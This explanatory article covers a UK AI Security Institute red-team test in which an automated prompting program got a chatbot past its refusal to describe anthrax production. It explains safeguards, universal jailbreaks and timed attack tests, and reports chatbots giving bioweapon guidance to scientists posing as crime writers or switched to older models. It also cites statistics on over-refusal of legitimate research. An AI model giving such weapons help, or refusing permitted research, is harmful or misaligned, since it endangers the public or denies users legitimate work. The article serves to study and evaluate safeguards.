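# The UK AI Security Institute's anthrax test of a chatbot (May 2026): what it showed about AI safeguards and government testing

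## What was reported in May 2026 and the terms needed to follow it

In May 2026 testers at the UK's AI Security Institute got an AI chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax, a bacterial disease with a long history as a weapon. The chatbot refused at first. Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur described the episode on 24 May in a feature for The New York Times, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Only a few paragraphs of the feature cover the test.

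It goes as follows. On a Tuesday, in an Edwardian government building by Parliament Square in London, four AI experts asked a chatbot in various ways for a list of what a person would need to make anthrax. The chatbot declined: "I'm sorry I can't help with that." The four then switched to a custom algorithm, a program that sent the chatbot thousands of automated questions and prompts. Eventually it answered. (A photograph published with the feature, taken at the institute's offices, carries the date 12 May 2026. That was a Tuesday, so it was probably the day.)

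According to the two reporters, the answer listed in detail the materials and equipment needed and included a step-by-step recipe that a person could follow at home. The New York Times printed neither the list nor the recipe, and it agreed to withhold the AI system's name for safety reasons. Readers therefore cannot tell which company's system gave the answer or how well the company had safeguarded it. "Recipe" is the reporters' word, and they do not mention anyone checking whether it would have worked.

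The testers work as a red team, a group that has permission to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses. For example, a bank might pay a red team to try to talk its way past the front desk. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist, leads the London team. OATML, the Oxford University research group where he is a doctoral student, lists him as a member of the institute's founding team and the founder of its group for testing companies' safeguards. "We try really hard to get the answers out," he told the reporters. When his team gets past a company's safeguards, it gives the company the results.

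The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading AI systems before and after release and advises the government on their risks, but it has no regulatory power. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. The trade body techUK (2025) noted in *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* that the government gave it a stronger focus on security when the name changed.

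### Why anthrax

Anthrax is an old disease of livestock and people. People can catch it by handling products from infected animals, eating undercooked meat or breathing in spores, the dormant form of the bacterium. It emerged as a biological weapon in the First World War, according to ABC17 News, an American local broadcaster. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) puts it in Category A, the class for agents that pose the greatest threat to public health. The suspected cause of a 1979 outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk was an accidental release from a weapons facility.

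The case that most people remember began in the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax bacteria started arriving at American news organisations and congressional offices less than a month after the attacks of 11 September. Between 4 October and 20 November, 22 people developed anthrax and five of them died, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Twelve of the 22 were mail handlers, according to *The Threat*, an archived CDC page. *Bioterrorism* (2003), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, identified the 22 cases as the first anthrax infections in the United States caused by an intentional release.

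The FBI's investigation took almost seven years. In August 2008 officials announced that they had been about to charge Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army biodefence laboratory, when he took his own life, so the case against him never went to trial.

Anthrax is a standard worry in biosecurity because it has killed people, as a weapon, within living memory. But the 2001 case is an imperfect guide to the risk from chatbots, because the man the FBI suspected was a specialist with a professional laboratory, and the worry about AI concerns people who have neither the training nor the laboratory. A model that explains, corrects and answers follow-up questions might replace some of the missing training, so that more people could make a serious attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment for governments by more than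 a hundred experts, discusses this possibility at length. According to the report, several major developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Some experts reply that, even with a chatbot's help, a novice would still face serious obstacles in getting the equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures.

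### Refusals, classifiers and account monitoring

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Chatbots usually have several, which work in different ways. The differences are easier to see in a harmless example, such as a bookshop chatbot that will discuss any detective novel in stock but must never reveal the culprit.

The first safeguard is refusal, which means the model has been trained to decline requests it judges harmful. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, from which it learns biology and chemistry among many other things. Nothing in that stage teaches it to decline a question. They then train it further on human judgements. People rate its answers, and the training adjusts the model's internal parameters to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it is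 the main method in use, according to Bengio and colleagues. If raters consistently prefer a polite refusal to a helpful reply when a question is dangerous, the model learns to refuse such questions politely.

The bookshop would do the same with a few thousand sample questions about endings. It cannot list every way a customer might ask, so it relies on the habit carrying over to questions outside the sample. It might also have its staff invent devious questions and train the chatbot on those too, which researchers call adversarial training. The model still contains the endings, because training has only changed how it tends to respond when someone asks about them.

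This matters for the London test because the model still has the knowledge if an attacker gets past its refusal. Developers can also target the knowledge itself, either by filtering dangerous material out of the training text or by using "unlearning" methods that try to suppress the knowledge after training. Bengio and colleagues see promise in filtering, especially across broad fields of knowledge, but point to its cost and errors. They judge current unlearning methods fragile. Biology poses a further difficulty because much of what could help a weapon-maker also helps doctors and vets. For example, a vet who asks how anthrax spreads through a herd should get an answer.

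Refusals sometimes fail, so developers put other systems around the model. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks dangerous ones. The bookshop's classifier would only have to read each reply before the customer sees it and block any that names the murderer. It would not need to be good at conversation. A customer who persuades the chatbot to reveal the name still has to get the reply past the classifier, which was not part of the conversation. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective at reducing misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get through them. A strict classifier will also block some harmless replies. If the murderer is called Rose, for example, it may block replies about gardening books.

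In account monitoring, the developer watches how a customer uses the service over time and can close the account if the pattern suggests harm. One question about a novel's last chapter means little, but a customer who has asked about the last chapters of four hundred novels probably has an improper purpose, even if the chatbot declined every time. Real cases are harder to judge. In September 2026 Dustin Volz reported, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, that Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, had shut down biological research by some of its users because it could not determine whether the purpose was legitimate. The same research can lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous pathogen.

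Developers increasingly combine these measures so that if a request gets past one, the next may stop it. This approach depends on the company running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run the model privately, so no company sees the conversation and the user can remove the safeguards.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should have blocked, such as a prompt that makes the bookshop's chatbot name the murderer in one novel. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests to the same model, as it would if the same prompt worked for every detective novel in the shop.

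Universal jailbreaks worry developers more because someone with a long and difficult project needs answers to many questions, including some that only come up halfway through. With a jailbreak that works on only one question, that person has to start again for the next. A universal jailbreak comes close to giving them the model without its safeguards. The New York Times feature describes success on a single subject and does not report whether the attack would have worked on others.

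Neither term implies that the answer is correct. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) defines jailbreaks by company policy, so an attack succeeds when the model produces something the developer's rules forbid. A customer who tricks the chatbot into naming the wrong murderer has still jailbroken it. The institute also cautions in the report that a model's compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

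### Uplift

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model beyond what other sources, such as the internet, would give. It is the difference between how well people perform with the model and how well they perform with only those other sources, and a striking answer from a chatbot does not measure either.

Suppose 100 customers use a jailbroken bookshop chatbot to find out how a famous old novel ends, and another 100 use an ordinary search engine. If 95 of the first group and 93 of the second succeed, the uplift is two percentage points, and the jailbreak has changed very little. If the novel came out this morning and nobody has posted the ending, the search group might score close to zero, and the same jailbreak would produce an uplift of 90 points or more. Uplift also depends on the person. The novel's author would learn nothing from the chatbot in either case, and a trained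 microbiologist might gain less than a beginner from a chatbot's account of basic laboratory work.

Researchers measure uplift by giving one group access to a model and comparing it with a group that has only the internet. They cannot do this with real weapons because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, even running or publishing such a study could break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often use harmless tasks that call for similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria or synthesising a medicine. They must judge how well success at these tasks predicts success with a real weapon, and much of the data that might settle the question is classified.

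### The kinds of evidence

The London test was a demonstration. A demonstration is the easiest kind of evidence to understand, and it shows that something can happen at least once, under the conditions of that day.

A timed test measures how hard a model's safeguards are to break by recording how many hours skilled attackers need to get past them. Testers can then compare one model with another, or this year's results with last year's. According to The New York Times, Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

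Companies publish their own evidence, mainly in system cards, which report a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Developers have far more access to their models than outsiders do, but no one has a stronger interest in how the results look.

Of these methods, only trials measure uplift directly, because they compare people who have the chatbot with people who do not. But trials are slow, and developers have often replaced the tested models by the time the results come out.

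The last method is to examine records of real use: accounts that companies have closed, threats that security services have investigated, and reports like the one Anthropic issued in September. These records concern people acting for their own purposes, while every other method relies on testers and volunteers. However, they include only the attempts that somebody noticed.

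## What a demonstration before journalists can and cannot show

The London anthrax test is the same sort of evidence as a medical case report, which describes one patient who had, for example, a strange reaction to a common drug. A case report cannot show how common the reaction is, because nobody has counted the patients who took the drug and felt fine. But a good case report also gives the drug, the dose and the patient's other medicines, and the public account of the anthrax test leaves out nearly all the equivalent details.

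*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what those equivalents might be. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, written after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria include the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, how the testers graded the answers and how well people do on the same task. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and caution that it would not be sufficient for red-teaming. Nobody should expect a newspaper feature to meet the standard, but it is a useful guide to what a reader of the feature would want to ask.

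### What the public account leaves out

The most important missing detail is the model's name, because models differ widely in how readily they refuse. For *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio put 542 expert-written prompts to 52 models. The most permissive model refused fewer than one in ten of the prompts it should have declined, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. *RefusalBench*, by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, found a similar spread in May 2026, the month of the London test. Given identical biological research prompts, 19 leading models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the time.

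What the London test shows depends on which chatbot was used. If the chatbot was weakly guarded, the test shows only that weak safeguards can be bypassed. If it was an open-weight model, the test shows almost nothing, since users can remove the safeguards anyway. But if it was one of the few that refuse almost everything, the testers got past some of the best safeguards on the market, and there would be little reason to trust the rest. The New York Times reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini. That makes this last, more worrying possibility easier to believe, though it does not identify the chatbot used in the demonstration.

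Even if they knew the chatbot's name, readers would need to know whether the testers faced the same safeguards as the public. Outside testers sometimes do not. When SecureBio examined two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the filter for biological content was off throughout. Testing with the filter off is a sensible way to find out what a model knows, but the results are a poor guide to what a customer could get from it.

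The difference can be large, because filters outside the model cause many of the refusals. Wintermute (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them as research agents, and found that the providers' filters triggered most of the refusals before the model had started to reason about the task. So if the London team worked without such filters, it defeated only the model's training, and the filters might still have blocked a member of the public. If the team used an ordinary account with all the safeguards on, then thousands of prompts about anthrax got past the filters and the company did not close the account in time, which would be much worse for the company.

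Safeguards also change quickly. SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% over about three months, after Google added a filter. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused less than before, and Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed. By August, a chatbot's safeguards may have been stronger or weaker than they were in a May test.

The reporters mention thousands of automated prompts in the run they watched, but they do not say whether the team had tried the program before, or on how many models or subjects. Hosts expecting journalists have a reason to pick something that works. That isn't dishonest, but it makes one success very weak evidence of how often the method works. If the program had got past the safeguards of only one model in ten, the anthrax answer would point to a fault in one product, whereas success against all ten would point to a fault in how the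 whole industry protects its products.

The feature's only indication of how long the anthrax test took is the word "eventually"; the six hours it mentions refer to a separate test on hacking tips. The time matters because a curious teenager could carry out an attack that takes ten minutes, but not one that takes four specialists a fortnight. Preparation time matters too, because somebody had to write the custom program. But anyone who obtains the finished program can run it, so a long preparation is reassuring only as long as outsiders don't have it.

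Finally, the feature describes the four testers as AI experts and doesn't mention a biologist checking the chatbot's answer. A wrong recipe would still be a safeguard failure, but it would add no danger. Even a correct recipe might not make a novice any more able to produce anthrax.

Forcing a model past its safeguards can make its answers worse, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the size of the loss depends heavily on the model. Across 28 jailbreaks, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost on average a third of its accuracy on science questions, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost under 8%. Answering those multiple-choice questions is very different from producing a working laboratory procedure. Still, an unchecked recipe from a strong model deserves more concern than one from a weak model, which is another reason to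 want to know which model was tested.

### What one success does establish

Despite these gaps, the test supports the narrow point that information can still be obtainable after a chatbot refuses the first request for it. The same chatbot declined a request and later answered it, and one such case is enough to disprove the assumption that a chatbot that refuses once will keep refusing.

SecureBio plans to add resistance to jailbreaks to its benchmark, but for now its refusal scores measure only how models respond to people who ask without a jailbreak. A model could refuse nearly every dangerous prompt in the set and still answer them when attacked with a program like the London team's. A high score is therefore reassuring only about users who give up when refused, though a low score is still a bad sign about the model.

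### The April transcripts

Less than four weeks before the anthrax story, the New York Times published a similar investigation by Gabriel J.X. Dance, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (29 April 2026). It drew on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with the newspaper.

The article opens with David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who has advised the US government on biological threats. An AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release. He told the newspaper that one evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot explained how to alter a notorious pathogen so that known treatments would not work. He said it also described releasing the pathogen in a large public transport system, with a plan for causing the most casualties and avoiding capture. Relman was so shaken that he went for a walk. He said the chatbot "was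 answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". He had signed a confidentiality agreement and did not name the company. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought them insufficient.

Most of the other conversations involve named products. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has probed chatbots for years, sometimes posing as a crime writer and often playing a version of himself. Gemini ranked pathogens for him by the damage they could do to the cattle industry. Claude gave him a recipe for a new toxin to sterilise rodents, which he believed a biologist could adapt to people fairly easily. ChatGPT refused to help him model the dispersal of biological material but, in the same conversation, modelled the spread of pollen over a large city, without any program being used to overcome its refusal.

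A scientist in the American Midwest, who asked for anonymity, requested a protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. Google's Deep Research, a tool that compiles long reports, gave him 8,000 words. He found errors in the response but thought it could still have been a good deal of help to someone with bad intentions. When the journalists themselves tried a standard jailbreak on ChatGPT, it discussed details of a lethal virus. So people without a government laboratory could get past at least some of the safeguards then in use.

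The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called some of the suggested ways of spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons specialist, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, compared making a virus to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. He doubted that amateurs could do much with such help, but he too worried about experienced people.

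OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all replied that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the pollen example did not "meaningfully increase" anyone's ability to do so. (The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.) Google's spokesperson said that Esvelt's chats came from an earlier Gemini model and that the company's biologists had judged them harmless and based on public information. The spokesperson added that the newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" requests, including the one for the virus protocol.

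Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act. She had a harder time with an example in which Claude refused to discuss a crop disease and suggested that the user switch to an older version, which then described in detail the conditions in which the disease does the most damage. Sanderford said the switch was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

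The companies and their critics may both be right, because they are mostly talking about different people. Kuhn and Palacios worry that a trained biologist could get a better plan, while the companies' claim that a transcript contains too little to act on is most convincing for a beginner. The public cannot judge this because the newspaper withheld the parts of the transcripts needed to do so.

The April conversations and the London test are hard to combine as evidence. In April, experts asked most of the questions. Esvelt can phrase a question as a virologist would, notice a wrong answer and ask a better question, so some of what he obtained came from his own knowledge. A novice might get less, or might not know which parts to believe, although Relman's remark suggests that a chatbot can also supply ideas its user lacks. In London, a program asked the questions. That attack may have required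 no knowledge of biology, but it required people who could build the program. It also had to overcome a refusal, which several of the April examples apparently did not.

The April evidence is easier to examine because it names companies. Google could specify which requests its newer models refuse, and others can test that claim. The London story named no company, so none had a specific claim to respond to.

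Neither report includes a test of whether the text was useful. The seven experts gave informed opinions, which is more than the London account offers, but they judged only the text. Esvelt had come somewhat closer in 2023, when he asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a deadly pathogen. He put the unassembled biological pieces into test tubes, and a colleague carried them in a box to a meeting at the White House. But this showed only what a genetic engineer could gather, and he left the hardest part undone. Neither report shows how often people with bad intentions try to get such help. In July, The Wall Street Journal found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make and use biological weapons and poisons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026).

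### How much to publish

Esvelt and other scientists told The New York Times that they worried about giving attackers a road map, but hoped publicity would push companies to make their products safer. Esvelt thinks companies cannot fix a problem if no expert warns them about it. That is a reason to tell the companies, which experts can do privately, as the London team does. Relman's case is a better argument for telling the public. He reported privately, the company made some changes, and he thought they fell short. Without the article, nobody outside would have known about the disagreement.

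McCaslin and colleagues add that published results help governments avoid both too much caution and too little. They also point to what happened when companies controlled the evidence about their own products, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions.

Withholding a recipe is clearly justified, but withholding the model's name is more debatable. While a weakness is still open, publishing the name helps attackers choose a target, but withholding it also spares the company embarrassment and leaves its customers uninformed. Publicity can also lead a company that fears the next transcript to refuse more biology requests, many of them legitimate. In tests by Wintermute, systems refused between 7% and 74% of legitimate research tasks, and many refused them at least as often as tasks with a concealed hazard. Sanderford acknowledged that Anthropic accepts some refusals of this kind.

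Most of the details missing from the London account would not be dangerous to publish. The institute could have said how many hours the attack took, how many other models it had tried, whether the filters used in the public version were on, and whether a biologist had read the answer, without helping anyone make anthrax. The number of hours might still be risky to publish, since a very short time could encourage imitators. The institute could wait to name the chatbot until the company had fixed the weakness.

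When details must stay secret, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer share them with an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. The UK institute ran the London test itself, so someone else would have to vouch for it, perhaps its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or a few biologists with security clearance. Journalists cannot easily fill that role. Reporters at States Newsroom, an American news organisation, have also watched a demonstration closed to the public, given by the nonprofit CivAI. Reporters at such events can confirm that an answer appeared on the screen, but it takes a biologist to judge whether the answer was any good.

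## The institute's timed tests of safeguards

In December 2025, five months before the anthrax test, the AI Security Institute published its Frontier AI Trends Report. The safeguards chapter gives the time that the institute's experts needed to break the safeguards of several unnamed models. The newspaper account of the anthrax test lacks figures of this kind. The report will inform British policy decisions, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

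### How the tests work

The institute times how long an expert posing as an attacker takes to find a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak must reliably produce forbidden answers that are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In the bookshop example, the testers would need one method that got the chatbot to name the right murderer in novel after novel, about as reliably as an equally capable chatbot with no instruction to withhold the name. The standard rules out methods that get past a refusal but badly damage the answers, as some jailbreaks did in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. It is a high standard in biology, because the best models outscore biologists with doctorates on the institute's own questions.

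The focus on universal jailbreaks assumes that an attacker needs a chatbot's help throughout a long project. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that making a biological weapon would take a non-expert months and dozens of questions to a chatbot, but it admitted that a shorter exchange might be enough. If someone could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help, they would need only a narrow jailbreak. That can't be harder to find than a universal one, since every universal jailbreak also works on the narrow subject. In that case, the institute's times would make the attacker's task look harder than it is.

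Without an agreed standard, people can disagree about whether a model has been broken. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after Anthropic launched it in June 2026, and that the company replied that it was not a real jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk to other researchers, Davies said outsiders find this confusing because every model looks easy to break on social media, while some companies' papers make it look very hard. He reported how long his team took to break models partly to clear up the confusion.

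### Ten minutes and seven hours

The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, but some took much longer to find than others. The chapter's best-known figures compare two leading models that came out six months apart. In both cases the testers wanted answers to requests about biological misuse. The older model took 10 minutes, because the tester could use an already public attack. The newer one took more than seven hours, and the tester had to invent a new attack. The institute puts the difference at "about 40 times". The two attacks worked about equally well.

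Several companies had added safeguards in the meantime, including new safety training and systems that monitor conversations as they happen. They were also putting more effort into finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly. Davies told his audience that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear that a model would take his team seven hours to jailbreak.

The improvement was uneven, however. Davies said his team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests on one model, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Some companies' latest models took around five hours to jailbreak, while others' took around 30 minutes. Models with open weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to the published summary of Davies's talk.

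These gaps between models on the market at the same time, and between subjects within one model, are almost as large as the gap between the older and newer models. A new model in late 2025 was not necessarily well protected. The institute found that basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up still worked on some very recent systems. Even within a single category of misuse, a model might refuse some dangerous requests and answer others without any jailbreak.

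Readers can infer little about how hard the anthrax test was from its subject alone. Biological misuse is one of the best-defended categories, so the London team may have faced strong safeguards. But if the chatbot came from one of the less careful developers, the team might have needed only minutes to get the same request past its safeguards.

### Does a more capable model resist better?

When Davies started in the field, some people hoped that models would become smart enough to understand what an attacker was trying to do and decline to help. The institute tested this idea with data from a public competition, run with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked models in many different situations. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a standard test of capability, with how often attacks on that model succeeded.

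There was very little connection between models' GPQA scores and their resistance to attack. The institute reports an R² of 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.31), on a scale where 0 means the scores don't help predict resistance and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Predicting each model's resistance from the best straight line through the data, instead of guessing the average every time, would cut the total squared error by only 9.7%. Davies described a positive trend in which more capable models did a bit better, but by far less than the fortyfold difference between the two models in the timed tests.

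He and the institute conclude that companies' effort and investment are the main cause of better safeguards. The R² alone cannot establish that, because it is evidence against one explanation but does not help choose among the others. A flawed capability test or noisy attack data would also lower it, and Davies himself describes the capability test, GPQA, as flawed.

The gap between five hours and 10 minutes is better evidence, because both times come from the same model. The model is equally intelligent in both tests, so intelligence cannot explain why breaking its safeguards took 30 times as long for biology as for fraud. The difference is that its developer has built extra protection around biology. The comparison is still imperfect, since the institute points out that a category with few innocent uses may be easier to defend. A company can block more requests about dangerous pathogens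 than about computer code, for example, without annoying many customers.

Newer results mostly support the investment explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of its models' own refusals, without classifiers, on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 5.8% of the prompts in the high-risk biology group, while GPT-6 Astra, which had new training against jailbreaks, resisted 97.3%. The comparison favors Astra because the prompts were designed to beat OpenAI's earlier models. But GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in the new family, also reached 73.8%, so a company does not need its most capable model to get most of the gain. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse too much. GPT-6 Sol scored between Luna and Astra, at 85.8%. Capability may therefore help somewhat once a company has done the training,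 at least in biology, though Luna did better than GPT-6 Sol in the cybersecurity group.

If the strength of safeguards depends mainly on investment, companies can make their models much harder to break whenever they choose to invest, but nothing ensures that the next powerful model will be well protected. The institute adds that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if its developer does not improve the systems around it to match.

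### What the hours measure

Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric" and said that his team was working on better ones. One problem is that the 10 minutes and the seven hours measure different things. The 10 minutes covered finding and applying an attack that someone else had already developed, but not the time that person spent developing it. The seven hours include developing the attack, so they are a fair measure of the difficulty for the first attacker but not for anyone who later obtains the finished attack.

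The time also depends on who is testing. The institute's team is unusually good. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than all of the company's other sources. The institute can also get help that most outsiders don't. For its work on OpenAI's biology safeguards, the company let testers see the reasoning of its internal monitoring systems and switched off some protections so that they could study the others separately. An outsider without that help would probably need longer, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. But nobody has published a way to convert expert hours into novice hours, and a novice might never succeed.

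The testers' skill also changes over time. Davies said his team had responded with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. If the testers improved during the six months between the two models, the fortyfold increase understates how much the safeguards improved. Likewise, a shorter time in a future test would not prove that safeguards had worsened.

Luck could also produce quite different times for two equally well-protected models. Under the rough assumption that an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of a search, the chance that the second model takes at least *r* times as long as the first is 1/(1 + *r*). For the 42-fold gap between the older and newer models, that is one in 43, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. For the tenfold gap between developers, it is one in 11, so luck is harder to rule out if each time comes from a single search.

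Even a real difference between two models does not establish a trend. The institute chose which pair to show, and it acknowledges that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on the systems and types of misuse measured. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* left out some of this caution. It carried the claim that the time had risen from minutes to several hours "across multiple model generations", but the published comparison has only two data points.

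The institute's warning that compliance may not indicate risk applies to this comparison, because the measure of success for these two models was how often they complied with requests they had been trained to refuse. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* repeats the warning beneath the chart. The standard of near-equal accuracy is consistent with this warning because it only compares a jailbroken model with an unprotected one. The jailbroken model can meet that standard and still be wrong wherever the unprotected one is wrong.

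Anthropic drew up a draft scale in 2026 that makes it easier to see what a time leaves out. It is for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, but the four questions it asks would make sense in biology too:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how much effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of the jailbreak in the first place

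Measuring expert time mainly helps answer the last of these questions. The institute's standard of success covers much of the second, because the jailbreak has to be universal. The first is about uplift, which timing can't measure.

### Is seven hours a long time?

On this view, the improvement from 10 minutes to seven hours is impressive engineering but would hardly hinder the attackers who matter most. A capable attacker would lose one working day in a weapons project lasting months.

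That argument is strong when the attackers are a group that includes someone with the institute's skills. It is much weaker when the attacker is a lone novice, who would have to become good at jailbreaking as well as at biology. Most of the worry about chatbots concerns such novices. Someone who spends hours sending forbidden requests also gives the company many chances to notice and close the account, and if the company repairs the weakness halfway through the project, the search has to begin again. OpenAI takes a similar view in the Astra document. It thinks some universal jailbreaks will probably always exist and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

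The institute does not expect safeguards to stop all misuse. It says the cost of building a model with any given ability has historically fallen quickly, so more and more developers can build one, and some of them will protect it badly. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and others can prepare. On that account, the seven hours matter more as a sign that the most capable models can be kept reasonably well guarded for a while than as a delay to one attacker.

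### Results since October 2025

The Trends Report covers models released up to October 2025, so it is old for this field. The list of posts on AISI's blog runs to late October 2026 and includes neither a second Trends Report nor a new timed test of biology safeguards. The institute did publish a test of safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but it covered hacking (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The best recent evidence therefore comes from other organisations, which use different measures.

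*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI in July 2026, measured the cost of an attack in dollars. FAR.AI's researchers built a program that combines known jailbreaking techniques in a vast number of ways and ran it against four leading models under identical conditions. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, then estimated how much an attacker with the program would have to spend to find one.

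Grok 4.5 had the weakest safeguards. A universal jailbreak, an attack that works in every area the researchers tested, from biology to hacking, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same method would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

This is consistent with the institute's finding that every system it tested could be broken. FAR.AI combined known techniques and held some attacks back, whereas the institute's testers invent new attacks. Only a new attack broke the newer model in the Trends Report, so FAR.AI's program might have found no jailbreak for it either. The headline prices also assume an attacker who puts in little effort. Applying expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks for some models about tenfold.

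The leaderboard does confirm that safeguards are uneven. FAR.AI found that every weakness was of a known type, with defences that other developers already use. It also notes that an attacker who fails against one chatbot can try another. The $58 model may matter more to an attacker than the $14,000 ones, provided that it is good enough at biology to be useful.

The developers' own evidence from September 2026 points the same way for the strongest models, though it includes no times to compare with the institute's. OpenAI reported that four private red teams looked for serious jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra and found none that met its criteria, even though they had more insight into the safeguards than ordinary customers do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests of how well safeguards withstand attack, but these deal with hacking. It also states that the model has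 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 should be a reasonable guide to it.

The best biology safeguards of 2026 seem harder to break than those of 2024, while the worst still seem easy to break. Public information doesn't show whether a skilled team would now need seven hours or seventy to break the best ones.

The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak may also be losing its meaning as a measure of safeguards, because people do less of the searching. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI estimated that one part of its automated testing of Astra took 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, counting only the computing for the model under attack. An expert can leave a program running overnight and have a jailbreak by morning. The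 expert might spend only 10 minutes on the work, as with the older model in the Trends Report, even if the safeguards were many times stronger.

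## Why thousands of automated attempts can succeed where one fails

A chatbot can refuse a question and later answer the same question, even though nobody has changed the chatbot. It writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time, usually picking each one partly at random from several candidates. Training makes a refusal by far the most likely reply to a dangerous question, but often leaves a small chance of a different reply. Someone who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal, but a program that asks thousands of times may also get one of the rare exceptions.

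### The arithmetic

Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of producing a forbidden answer, and no attempt affects any other. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Say the bookshop chatbot names the murderer once in every 2,000 attempts on average (an invented figure). A customer who types the question 20 times has about a 1% chance of getting the name. With 100 attempts the chance is about 5%, and with 3,000 it is about 78%.

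The shop could respond by training the chatbot to slip ten times less often, which cuts *p* to 1/20,000:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, *p* = 1/2,000 | Chance of at least one success, *p* = 1/20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 5% | about 0.5% |
| 3,000 | about 78% | about 14% |
| 30,000 | almost 100% | about 78% |

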